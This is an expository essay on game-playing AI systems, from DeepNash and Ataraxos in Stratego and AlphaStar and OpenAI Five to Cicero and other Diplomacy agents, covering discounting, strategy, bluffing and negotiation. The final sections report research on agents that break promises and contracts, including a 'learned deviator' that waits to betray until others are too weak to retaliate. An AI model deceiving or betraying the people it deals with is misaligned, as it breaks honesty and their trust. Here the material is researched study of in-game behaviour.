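Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash without a discount, as described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They stored complete games and worked backwards from the end, so they didn't have to estimate the result of an unfinished game. But they did change the reward at each move, using a term that discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference policy. They replaced the reference policy at intervals, which steers learning towards an equilibrium strategy.

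Long games exposed a different problem in DeepNash. A program can count a late win in full and still do badly against an opponent who makes harmless moves and waits for it to blunder. DeepNash was vulnerable to this because its policy gave every legal move some probability, including bad ones. If the chance of a blunder were 0.1% a move, the chance of at least one in 500 moves would be 39%. Perolat and colleagues fixed this by removing moves with very low probabilities.

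### Winning without hurrying

Without a discount, an agent may put off a reward forever. In an example from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent can claim a single reward of (k − 1)/k at any step k. Waiting until step 10 earns 0.9, and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99. If the agent will live for 1,000 steps, it should wait until the last one. If it lives forever, waiting one more step is always better, so it never claims the reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it would claim 0.75 at step 4.

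Board games end, so a program can't put off winning forever, but it can take much longer than necessary. Training like AlphaZero's gives a win a value of 1, whether checkmate comes in 5 moves or 50. Small errors in the network's estimates may therefore decide which one the program plays, as with AlphaGo's slack moves. Members of a computer chess forum called these delays "trolling" in the thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. One of them noted that a version of the engine Komodo with a similar search also delayed its wins, so the neural network may not have been the only cause.

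Leela's developers later added the moves-left head, an output that predicts how many ply remain in the game. Leela's search can use this prediction to prefer the shorter of two winning lines. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) lists the moves-left head among the features that the original AlphaZero lacked.

A discount would also have encouraged faster wins, but it could have made Leela take more risks. Suppose one move wins in 10 moves 95% of the time, another wins in 60 moves 99% of the time, and any other result counts as 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.999 per move, the faster line is worth 0.941 and the safer one 0.932, so the program would give up four wins in a hundred to finish sooner. Preferring shorter games only when the chances of winning are nearly equal avoids this.

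### A training discount is not a preference

γ is a training setting, not a reliable measure of how patient the trained program is. Researchers often choose its value for practical reasons, and Fedus and colleagues note that it affects how stable learning is. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 1 minute to 14 during the project, but its goal was always for the program to win. During a match, the network computes action probabilities from its observations without using γ.

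In some agents, the discount directly determines the choice. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes agents that use a discount function to plan as they act. Changing the function changed when the agents collected distant rewards, and one kind of discounting made them procrastinate.

The training discount still affects what a policy like OpenAI Five's learns, as the choice between gold and a tower shows, but the exact discount can't be inferred from the behaviour. In the four-state chain, the long route is worth γ³ at A, so it beats an immediate 0.5 for any γ above about 0.79. Agents trained with discounts as different as 0.8 and 0.99 would both take the long route.

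Psychologists study people's time preferences by offering them choices. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who takes $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but prefers $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. No single γ fits both choices, because anyone who takes the money today must have a γ below 0.91 per day and should then also take the earlier payment a year from now. A similar test of OpenAI Five would keep the trained network fixed and vary only the delay before a reward. The horizon experiment instead varied the discount used in training and recorded who won, so it shows which discount produced a stronger player but doesn't measure how that player values time.

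## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, 2019: strategy against speed of execution

Unlike chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 run in real time and require players to carry out their decisions quickly and accurately, so a program may beat a person through better execution alone. StarCraft players call the control of individual units "micro". "Macro" covers longer-range choices, such as how many workers to build, which technologies to buy and when to attack. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both beat leading professionals, but a win is good evidence of long-range strategy only if micro did not decide it.

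### How AlphaStar learned its strategies

In StarCraft II, workers gather the resources that pay for buildings, technology and an army. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and they lose when all their buildings are gone. Many economic decisions have a delayed payoff. For example, spending resources on a worker makes the army smaller now but larger a few minutes later.

AlphaStar could learn such trade-offs from human games. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to predict the players' actions in 971,000 replays. The network also received a summary of what the player built in each game, including the first 20 buildings and units, so it learned how play continues from a given build order. After this training alone, it rated above 84% of human players.

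Reinforcement learning then rewarded the result of the match, with no discount for delay, and in some games also rewarded following a human build order. Without the second reward, an agent that already fought well with ground units would do worse when it first tried aircraft, and would probably give them up before learning to use them. The finished agents chose their own build orders when they played people.

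Self-play has another problem in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. An agent that trains only against its latest copy can go round such a cycle without improving. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), learned to beat everyone in the league, including older versions of themselves.
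- Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league gave main agents extra practice against the opponents they lost to most often. If an agent wins a share x of its games against an opponent, the matchmaking formula weights that opponent by (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A main agent therefore keeps facing an exploiter's trick until it learns to counter it. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

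An earlier league also produced sacrifices. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, describes early agents that favoured risky all-out attacks. Later agents instead built extra workers, or sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. The player loses two units immediately but gains later, because the opponent has fewer resources to spend. DeepMind does not say how often this worked.

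### Ten wins and a dispute about speed

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and Synced (2019) reported that they were played on a relatively old version of the game. TLO does not normally play Protoss, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out.

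DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Critics replied that a player's average action rate can be much lower than its rate during a fight. A player who made 1,500 actions a minute during 20 seconds of fighting and 238 a minute the rest of the time would average 280 over a ten-minute game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players, and that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure. AlphaStar could also observe all visible units on the map without having to move a camera as a person does.

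DeepMind's conclusion drew on a second version of AlphaStar, which had to move a camera and was almost as strong on the company's internal ratings. This is fair evidence that the wider view mattered little, but much weaker evidence about bursts of fast actions, because the comparison didn't vary speed.

AlphaStar's macro was also in doubt. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a match report on the StarCraft site Team Liquid, lists AlphaStar's overproduction of workers among the decisions that professionals would question. DeepMind had presented this as a strategy that emerged in the league. AlphaStar's wins don't settle who was right, since good micro can make up for a poor economic decision.

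### The game that AlphaStar lost

MaNa won an exhibition game against a version of AlphaStar that had to control the camera and had trained for only seven days. He repeatedly harassed its base with a warp prism, a flying transport. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* recalls that AlphaStar followed the prism with three Oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units, when a single Phoenix could have destroyed it. Another viewer, commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, says the problem was that AlphaStar responded the same way every time.

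These are spectators' comments on one game, and the version of AlphaStar that lost had little training. Still, lack of speed is a poor explanation for the mistake. Building a Phoenix would have used resources immediately but might have stopped the harassment for the rest of the game, so AlphaStar missed a fairly simple investment.

### Stricter limits and the ladder

Later in 2019, Vinyals and colleagues tested a new version of AlphaStar on the game's official online ladder, where it played people under anonymous accounts. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) summarises the changes.

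| | Matches of December 2018 | Ladder games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | All visible units at once | Through a camera |
| Actions | Looser limit | At most 22 in five seconds |
| Result | 10–0 against two professionals | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

The new limit amounted to 264 actions a minute, although one of AlphaStar's actions could count as up to three on the game's own counter. TLO, who advised on the limits and became an author of the paper, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

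AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all at Grandmaster level, the top league of human players. This is very strong play, but not clearly better than that of the best professionals. The professional player TLO had an average rating of 6,336, and by the ladder's formula the Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against a player with that rating. Each race's final rating comes from only 30 games. Vinyals and colleagues caution that testing under these conditions does not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

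Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different speed limits, using one map and one match-up. Tighter limits made the agents much weaker, so speed did matter. Surprisingly, looser limits made them weaker too. The researchers suggest that agents allowed more actions may have refined their micro instead of learning a variety of strategies.

The experiment makes it unlikely that AlphaStar's strength came from speed alone, but it doesn't show how much came from micro and how much from macro. A more direct test would keep AlphaStar's build orders and attack timing, slow its control of units, and count how many games it still won.

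### Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

DeepMind's two announcements about AlphaStar do not mention feints, and neither does the paper by Vinyals and colleagues. A feint means moving troops towards one place to draw defenders away and then attacking another, which StarCraft rewards because the opponent sees only part of the map. The often repeated claim that AlphaStar learned to feint therefore rests, at best, on someone's interpretation of the games.

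DeepMind released replays of AlphaStar's games, so people can check whether it feinted. An army that turns back may have met a strong defence, so a retreat alone is not enough evidence. Better evidence would be AlphaStar advancing and turning back more often when the opponent could see its army, then attacking where the defenders had left. Even a real feint could have come from the human replays that AlphaStar learned to imitate.

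### OpenAI Five against professionals and the public

OpenAI Five lost most of its early games against top teams. In August 2018 it won one game and lost two against Team Secret, then lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. The win took 17 minutes, and the four losses took 39 to 53 minutes. Berner and colleagues list 12 games against professional teams from October 2018 to April 2019, and OpenAI Five won all of them, including the two against OG.

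OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, but the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%. The 42 losses came against 29 teams.

OpenAI Five had some advantage in execution. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test, and it received all the available information at every step, whereas people have to click around the map to find it. It had not learned all of its strategy. Hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought, and a separate search chose the heroes before each game, using the program's own estimates of which line-ups would win. In the first game against OG, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG chose its first hero.

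Berner and colleagues describe how OpenAI Five's style of play changed during training. Early versions went for large fights instead of gathering resources. They won quickly if the fights went well and had no way to recover if they didn't, which fits the short win and long losses of August 2018. Later versions gathered resources instead of fighting when they were behind. They also concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, depriving the others to make the team stronger later.

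But the final version also used up items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who often save them for a better moment. Berner and colleagues present all this as a broad description and warn that the shaped rewards probably influenced the style of play.

About five minutes into its first game against OG, OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession, and its estimated chance of winning fell. By about the 18th minute the estimate had risen to 95%, and OpenAI Five went on to win. Nothing suggests that it gave up the heroes on purpose, so the early loss shouldn't be counted as a sacrifice.

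### Predicting objectives from the program's memory

If OpenAI Five was working towards distant objectives, its memory might contain information about them. Raiman and colleagues tested this with their small networks, which predicted the team's next targets from its memory. The predictions did not feed back into OpenAI Five's training, so they could not have put that information there.

Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 games to choose the threshold for counting a prediction as positive, then measured accuracy on 1,000 games of self-play. They plotted the accuracy without giving exact figures. Accuracy in predicting the team's own objectives had roughly levelled off after 10,000 of the 56,000 training versions, but later versions allowed correct predictions further in advance. In the abstract, they describe planning "minutes" ahead, but their results support only 30 to 90 seconds.

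The predictions also changed with events. In the second game against OG, they indicated an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds, the team had approached that tower, and the predictions also included a tower in the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend, the predicted attack disappeared.

That could reflect a team revising its plan or only a forecast being updated. The networks could also predict which buildings the enemy would destroy, and OpenAI Five was not planning those attacks. Its memory may simply record that several heroes are walking towards a tower, which is enough to predict an attack. The existing results therefore don't show that the information in the memory directed the attacks. A stronger test would be to change the part of the memory that predicts an attack and see whether the heroes then go elsewhere.

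### Generals.io: strategy learned from wins and losses alone

AlphaStar relied on human games and OpenAI Five on rewards for intermediate events, so neither shows how much long-range strategy a program can learn from results alone. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides a better test. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid that is mostly hidden from them, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Each player makes at most one move per half-second turn, so a program can't win through bursts of rapid actions.

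Capturing a castle trades a loss now for a later gain. A neutral castle holds 40 to 50 units, and a player must lose that many to take it. The castle then produces one unit every second turn, so replacing the lost units takes 80 to 100 turns. Until then the player has a smaller army, and an opponent who notices can attack.

Straka and colleagues gave the agent +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount and no reward for castles, land or units. The agent learned without human games and trained only against its current self, in games that averaged about 730 turns.

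The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67. It also beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, by 32 to 18, though this is weaker evidence that the agent is the better player (one-sided p = 0.032). Over two months on the public ladder, it won 82.5% of its rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

The designers did help in one way, by starting training with the two generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increasing the distance in stages to between 17 and 28. On a full-size map, an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy general, so it would have had hardly any wins to learn from. At the shorter distances, wins came quickly and often, and what the agent learned from them could carry over to longer games.

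Straka and colleagues also compared this reward with a shaped one that gave extra credit for having more land and units than the opponent. They trained four smaller agents with each reward. After 24 hours the shaped agents led by about 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning roughly 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to about 90 points. Shaping sped up learning, and the trend suggests that its advantage may shrink further with more training, though the lead held up in two of the four pairs.

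An earlier agent for the same game did badly without reward shaping. Self-play made it too aggressive, and the shaped version beat it in 71.9% of games. The new result shows that rewarding only wins doesn't inevitably lead to this. It doesn't show that the same approach would work in Dota 2, where games have far more steps.

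## DeepNash and Ataraxos, 2022 to 2026: hidden pieces and material given up for information

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces and tries to capture the other side's Flag. The players arrange their pieces in secret, then take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces. The lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal.

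Each side has one 10, the highest piece, followed by one 9, two 8s, three 7s, and so on down to eight Scouts, which rank 2, and one Spy, which ranks 1. The Spy can capture the 10, but only by attacking it. Bombs cannot move, and they destroy any attacker except a Miner, which ranks 3. A Scout can cross several empty squares in one move, while other movable pieces move one square at a time.

A piece that wins a battle stays on the board with its rank exposed, which helps the opponent. Suppose Blue's hidden 9 captures a 6. Red is a piece down but now knows where the 9 is, and that none of Blue's other hidden pieces is the 9. Red's 10 can hunt it safely, and Red's 8s can keep away from it. Blue may therefore do better to decline the capture, or to give up pieces of its own to find out where Red's strongest pieces are.

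In Stratego, a player can arrange the 40 pieces in more than 10^33 ways, so a program can't work out a strategy for every arrangement the way Pluribus did for every possible hand in poker.

### How DeepNash learned to mix its moves

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play and reached the level of strong human players in 2022. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains that DeepNash plays without search and without an explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces. Its network takes in what DeepNash can observe and gives each legal move a probability. The network may still estimate the hidden pieces internally, but the design doesn't require it to.

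In matching pennies, ordinary self-play can circle the half-and-half equilibrium without settling on it, much like the cycles that AlphaStar's league was built to avoid. DeepNash's learning rule, Regularised Nash Dynamics, prevents this by repeating three steps:

1. It alters the reward. An action loses reward if the current policy plays it more often than a reference policy does, and gains reward if the current policy plays it less often.
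2. Both sides learn with the altered reward until their policies settle.
3. The settled policies become the new reference policies, and the process starts again.

If r is the original reward, π(a) the probability of the player's action under the current policy and ρ(a) its probability under the reference policy, the altered reward is

r − η log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + η log(π′(b)/ρ′(b))

The last term makes the same adjustment for the opponent's action b, but with the opposite sign, so one side's gain is still the other's loss. The constant η sets how strong the adjustment is.

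Suppose η is 1, and the first reference policies have Even playing heads 90% of the time and Odd 50%. With the altered reward, learning settles where Even plays heads 77% of the time and Odd 25%. At those rates, tails would win Even 0.49 pennies a round and heads would lose 0.49. But the adjustment adds 0.16 to heads and takes 0.83 from tails, so each loses Even about a third of a penny and Even has no reason to change. Repeating the steps brings both players close to half-and-half:

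| Times repeated | Even plays heads | Odd plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 23% |
| 4 | 35% | 48% |
| 6 | 49% | 58% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% |

The players' strategies still circle the equilibrium, but each circle is smaller than the last. In Stratego, DeepNash can only approximate these steps with a neural network, so it reaches an approximate equilibrium at best. The learning rule has no term for information or bluffing. Habits that let the opponent guess a piece's rank become less frequent during training because they lose games.

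### Behind by a 7 and an 8

In one published position from a game against a human player, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, while its opponent still had all seven pieces ranked 7 or higher. But DeepNash had identified five of them, including the 9 and the 10, and its own key pieces were still hidden.

DeepNash's value function gave the position an expected result of 0.403, or about a 70% chance of winning if draws are ignored, and DeepNash went on to win. The value function had learned that knowing the opponent's pieces can outweigh being behind in material, much as AlphaZero's value function learned that active pieces can outweigh a pawn.

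It is less certain whether DeepNash gave up the 7 and the 8 to get that information. Perolat and colleagues write in their announcement that it "sacrificed" them, but in their research paper they write only that it lost them. An attack on an unknown piece may be a gamble on winning the battle, even though losing also reveals the piece. The estimate of 70% shows that DeepNash was well placed afterwards. To call the losses a sacrifice, one would also need to compare its estimates for each attack, made beforehand, with those for safer moves.

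A second position is better evidence that DeepNash's policy accounted for secrecy. DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its hidden 9 but didn't. The paper suggests that keeping the 9 hidden was worth more than the 6. This kind of patience forgoes a gain without losing anything, like leaving two free boxes in dots and boxes.

### Two bluffs and a trap

In its best-known bluff, DeepNash used a hidden Scout to chase the opponent's known 8, which the Scout could not beat. DeepNash's 9 was already gone, so the opponent concluded that the pursuer was probably the 10 and tried to lure it into an ambush by their Spy. The Spy lost to the Scout. This left the opponent with no piece that could capture DeepNash's 10 and survive, an advantage that could last for the rest of the game.

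When Blue passes off a Scout as a 10, it has to move the Scout one square at a time, because a longer move would reveal the piece. Blue also risks very little. Suppose that capturing a Scout would improve Red's expected result by 0.02, and losing the 8 to a 10 would worsen it by 0.10. Red then gains on average by attacking the pursuer only if it is a Scout more than five times in six. Blue could therefore chase with a Scout up to five times for every chase with the 10 without making it profitable for Red to attack. This calculation leaves out the value to Red of finding the 10, which would reduce how often Blue could bluff.

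In another position, the opponent mistook DeepNash's hidden 10 for a weaker piece. Poker players call this a trap, and it may draw an attack that the 10 will win. In the third example, DeepNash bluffed by using a Scout as if it were the Spy. A hidden piece that approaches a known 10 might be the Spy, so the opponent has to treat it as a threat even if it is harmless.

These positions show that DeepNash's play could mislead experienced people, but its developers selected the positions and did not report how often it bluffed. DeepNash also randomises between moves of similar value, so a Scout may sometimes chase an 8 by chance. A systematic test would compare how often DeepNash chases an 8 with a Scout and how often it does so with a piece that can capture the 8.

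### How strong DeepNash was

DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against the best earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played people on the Gravon website and won 42 of 50 ranked games, which gave it one of the three highest ratings in the site's history. Perolat and colleagues describe these opponents as top experts.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, dispute that description. Most players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25. The opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit in later games.

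Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, Ataraxos, but a later result supports their criticism. In demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Together, the two results suggest that DeepNash played at a strong human level but below the best players.

### Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces

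Sokota and colleagues posted their work on Ataraxos in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. Ataraxos also learned entirely from self-play, but it has several networks and adds search. One network arranges the 40 pieces before the game and another chooses the moves.

The arrangement network learns directly from final results. The move network learns mostly from value estimates, as OpenAI Five did, but its training looks even fewer decisions ahead. An improvement in the estimate counts half as much with each further turn the player takes, so one that comes seven turns later counts for less than 1% of its full weight. Giving up a piece to identify the opponent's 10 therefore earns credit mainly if the estimate rises within a few turns.

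To keep Ataraxos's play varied, training also pulls the move network towards a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. Unlike DeepNash's reference policy, this one never changes, but the pull towards it weakens to about a sixteenth of its initial strength after 10,000 rounds of training. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, Ataraxos improved rapidly at first, but its play later lost its variety and often became easy to exploit.

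Before each move in a match, Ataraxos searches in four steps:

1. A third network, trained on self-play games, proposes likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. Starting from these arrangements, Ataraxos tries every legal move and plays on for 40 ply, using the move network for both sides. It does this 1,000 times in all.
3. It averages the value estimates at the end of these continuations for each move.
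4. It raises the probability of moves with higher averages, then picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

The fourth step deliberately changes the probabilities only a little. Suppose the move network and the random reference each give two moves equal probability, and the search rates one of them 0.02 higher. Ataraxos then plays the better move about 71% of the time. In one test, the researchers removed the part of the formula that keeps the search close to the move network. Without it, the same 0.02 difference would favour the better move by about 22,000 to 1. Ataraxos's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 that the move network scores without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to the search exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

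Ataraxos's long-range play relies less on its search than the 40-ply depth suggests. Cutting the depth to 10 ply lowered its rating by only 29 points, within the margin of error. Much of its judgement about the later game probably comes from its networks, as AlphaZero's comes from its value output.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer earned extra money for each win or draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and return to it in later games. Soon afterwards, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship.

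This is much stronger evidence than DeepNash's result on Gravon, and it justifies calling Ataraxos superhuman. The two programs never played each other. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
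| Search during play | None | 1,000 continuations of 40 ply |
| World Championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

According to the revised paper, players noticed that Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than people do but used others that people consider far too risky. They also noticed that its movements gave away little about the ranks of its pieces, that it played well with less information than its opponent, and that it kept its Scouts until late in the game more often than people do. Sacrificing a Scout early identifies a piece at once, but a Scout kept in reserve can be used later to cross the board and identify a piece or to bluff.

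Some players called Ataraxos's gambles arrogant, and it seemed unnaturally lucky to them. A gamble can look like luck to the person it beats, even if it has a good expected result. These are only impressions, however. Sokota and colleagues give no figures for how often Ataraxos bluffed or how often its gambles succeeded, and they do not identify particular material sacrifices in the games against Niemeijer.

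The Ataraxos paper reports that the AI surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time, so an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs can't be sure that the Flag is behind them.

Ataraxos also played patiently, and its games against Niemeijer lasted between 165 and 1,420 moves. When behind, it stalled and harassed his pieces to slow him down. In game 11 it accepted an early draw because it estimated that a draw was better than attacking. The match rules limited waiting by declaring a draw after 200 moves without a battle. Ataraxos trained with a limit of 100, which made it stronger, perhaps because the shorter limit discouraged aimless moves.

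The project's website, Ataraxos, has recordings of all 20 games, so researchers could count how often a hidden weak piece chased a stronger one, and how often Ataraxos gave up a high-ranked piece to identify another. To tell whether Ataraxos gave up an 8 deliberately for information or lost it through a bad guess, they would also need its value estimates for the moves it rejected.

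## Cicero and other Diplomacy agents, 2022 to 2026: alliances, promises and betrayal

Poker and Stratego players mislead an opponent through their actions, while Diplomacy players can also make promises and break them. In the board game, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders at the same time, and they are free to break any agreement.

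Players need agreements because units of equal strength block each other. An army that attacks another army fails on its own but succeeds if a second unit supports it, and that unit can belong to another player. Supporting an ally may bring nothing this turn but earn help in a later one, so an alliance can produce delayed payoffs. Allies also have a reason to betray each other, because a player whose armies are away fighting someone else has left centres undefended. An attack on an ally, which players call a stab, wins centres at once, but the victim may retaliate later.

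Meta's program Cicero, announced in 2022, was the first to reach strong human level in the full game, negotiating in ordinary English.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why self-play alone was not enough. When players can cooperate, a program that trains only against copies of itself may learn habits that people do not share. One of their earlier algorithms was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly in games with several people. They therefore tied Cicero to human play, using records of about 125,000 online games. Cicero went through these steps before sending a message:

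1. It predicted what each player would do. An imitation model, trained on the human games, read the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations, and gave each likely set of orders a probability.
2. It shifted those predictions towards orders that would benefit the player giving them, with a penalty for departing from the imitation model.
3. It chose its own orders as the best reply to the shifted predictions.
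4. It picked the orders it wanted the other player to give, from among those the player might plausibly accept. A language model then wrote candidate messages to fit both players' orders.
5. Filters removed candidates that made no sense, contradicted the planned orders or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero updated its plan as messages came in, and when the negotiation time ran out it submitted its latest orders.

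In step 2, the probability that a player chooses orders a is proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability, Q(a) is the player's expected final score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England withdraws and a 20% chance that it attacks, and attacking would raise England's expected score from 0.20 to 0.23. With λ at 0.1, the probability of an attack rises to 25%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to 83%. Cicero used six values between 0.001 and 0.3, adjusted for the position, to allow both for players who behave as people usually do and for players who take whatever pays best. It had no separate lie detector for incoming messages and relied on this calculation instead.

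The expected scores came from a value function trained by self-play, with a similar penalty for departing from human play. Cicero simulated only the current turn, then used this function to estimate the final result from the new position.

To train Cicero's language model, Meta's team labelled each message in the human games with the orders that its wording implied. They could not use the players' actual orders as labels, because a player might write "I'll support you" and then attack. Instead, they predicted the labels with another model, whose training data left out the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. To find those turns, they estimated how likely the next turn was to bring a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The language model learned to write messages that matched the orders it received, and during play it received the orders that Cicero planned to give.

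### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped after eight game years if nobody had won. In that case, each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. If one player had 10 centres and the other six had 4 each, the leader would score 100/196, or 51%, and each of the others 8%. This scoring favours players who grow at their neighbours' expense, even if they never reach the 18 centres needed to win.

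Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An average player scores 14.3%, a seventh of the total. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

Cicero's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website said it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell players about Cicero until the experiment was over. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that some people in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. The league also hid usernames, so players could not easily hold a grudge from one game to the next.

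### What kept Cicero's alliances together

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of players' actions on the current turn. Although its value function looked ahead to the end of the game, Cicero did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the remaining turns. It could estimate whether a request would bring support now, but not whether breaking a promise would lose it support five turns later.

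The design described in the supplement could explain why Cicero nevertheless cooperated with people for long stretches. Its imitation model took past messages and orders as input, as well as current ones. If two players have helped each other for several turns, people in their place often continue, so the model would predict that the ally will cooperate again. Cooperating is then often Cicero's best reply, so the alliance can last without a long-term plan as long as the prediction stays the same.

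Cicero's value function took the latest orders as input, but not messages, and it was trained on play that stayed close to human play. If people tend to retaliate after an attack, the positions that follow will have lower values for the attacker. Cicero could therefore learn some of the harm a stab does to its own prospects, but not the additional harm from having promised peace beforehand.

Cicero also had a small preference for orders that fitted its conversations. It chose the orders with the highest value of

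Q(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

Suppose that after Cicero promises to support France, the imitation model gives the promised orders a probability of 90% and a stab 1%. The second term then gives the promised orders an advantage of 0.003 × log 90, or 0.0135, so Cicero would stab France if that raised its expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points. That threshold is small compared with an average player's score of 14.3%, so most of Cicero's restraint must have come from the predictions and the value function.

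Conversation helped Cicero coordinate with people. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in its league games with those it would have given before any messages on that turn. Its final orders produced 2.6 coordinated support moves per game, in which one player supported a move that another actually made. The earlier orders would have produced 2.1, and the human players managed 3.5.

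In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% with conversation and 13.7% without it. This gap overstates the value of what Cicero wrote, because sending about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%, and removing the link between messages and planned orders did no harm. In human games, frequent friendly messages tend to accompany friendly behaviour, so the imitating programs treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship, but real people may be harder to win over.

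### When breaking a contract pays

DeepMind's *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied the same temptation with simpler agents that could not use English. Pairs of agents agreed on contracts that covered only the next turn and either banned attacks on each other or specified the exact orders both sides would give. When every contract was binding, agents that could negotiate exact orders won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not negotiate.

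The researchers then let some agents break contracts. The more sophisticated of these "deviators" assumed that their partners would keep their contracts and looked for the orders that would best exploit this. They won two to almost three times as often as opponents that always kept their contracts.

Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. Some agents refused all further contracts with a player who had broken one. Others, called sanctioning agents, punished the player for the rest of the game by choosing the action with the highest value of

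own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning

Suppose one action leaves the sanctioning agent with a 20% chance of winning and the offender with 25%, while another leaves them with 18% and 15%. The agent chooses the second action because it turns a 5-point deficit into a 3-point lead. A sound chess sacrifice improves the player's expected result, but this punishment worsens the agent's own result to hurt the offender more. The researchers wrote the punishment rule themselves rather than having the agents learn it. When most players followed the rule, deviators won less often than the agents they tried to cheat.

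Kramár and colleagues next looked for the best way to break contracts against six sanctioning agents. Their "learned deviator" keeps every contract until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tested pairs of thresholds for these two conditions, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair, and kept the pair with the highest win rate.

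| | Contracts not to attack | Contracts for exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
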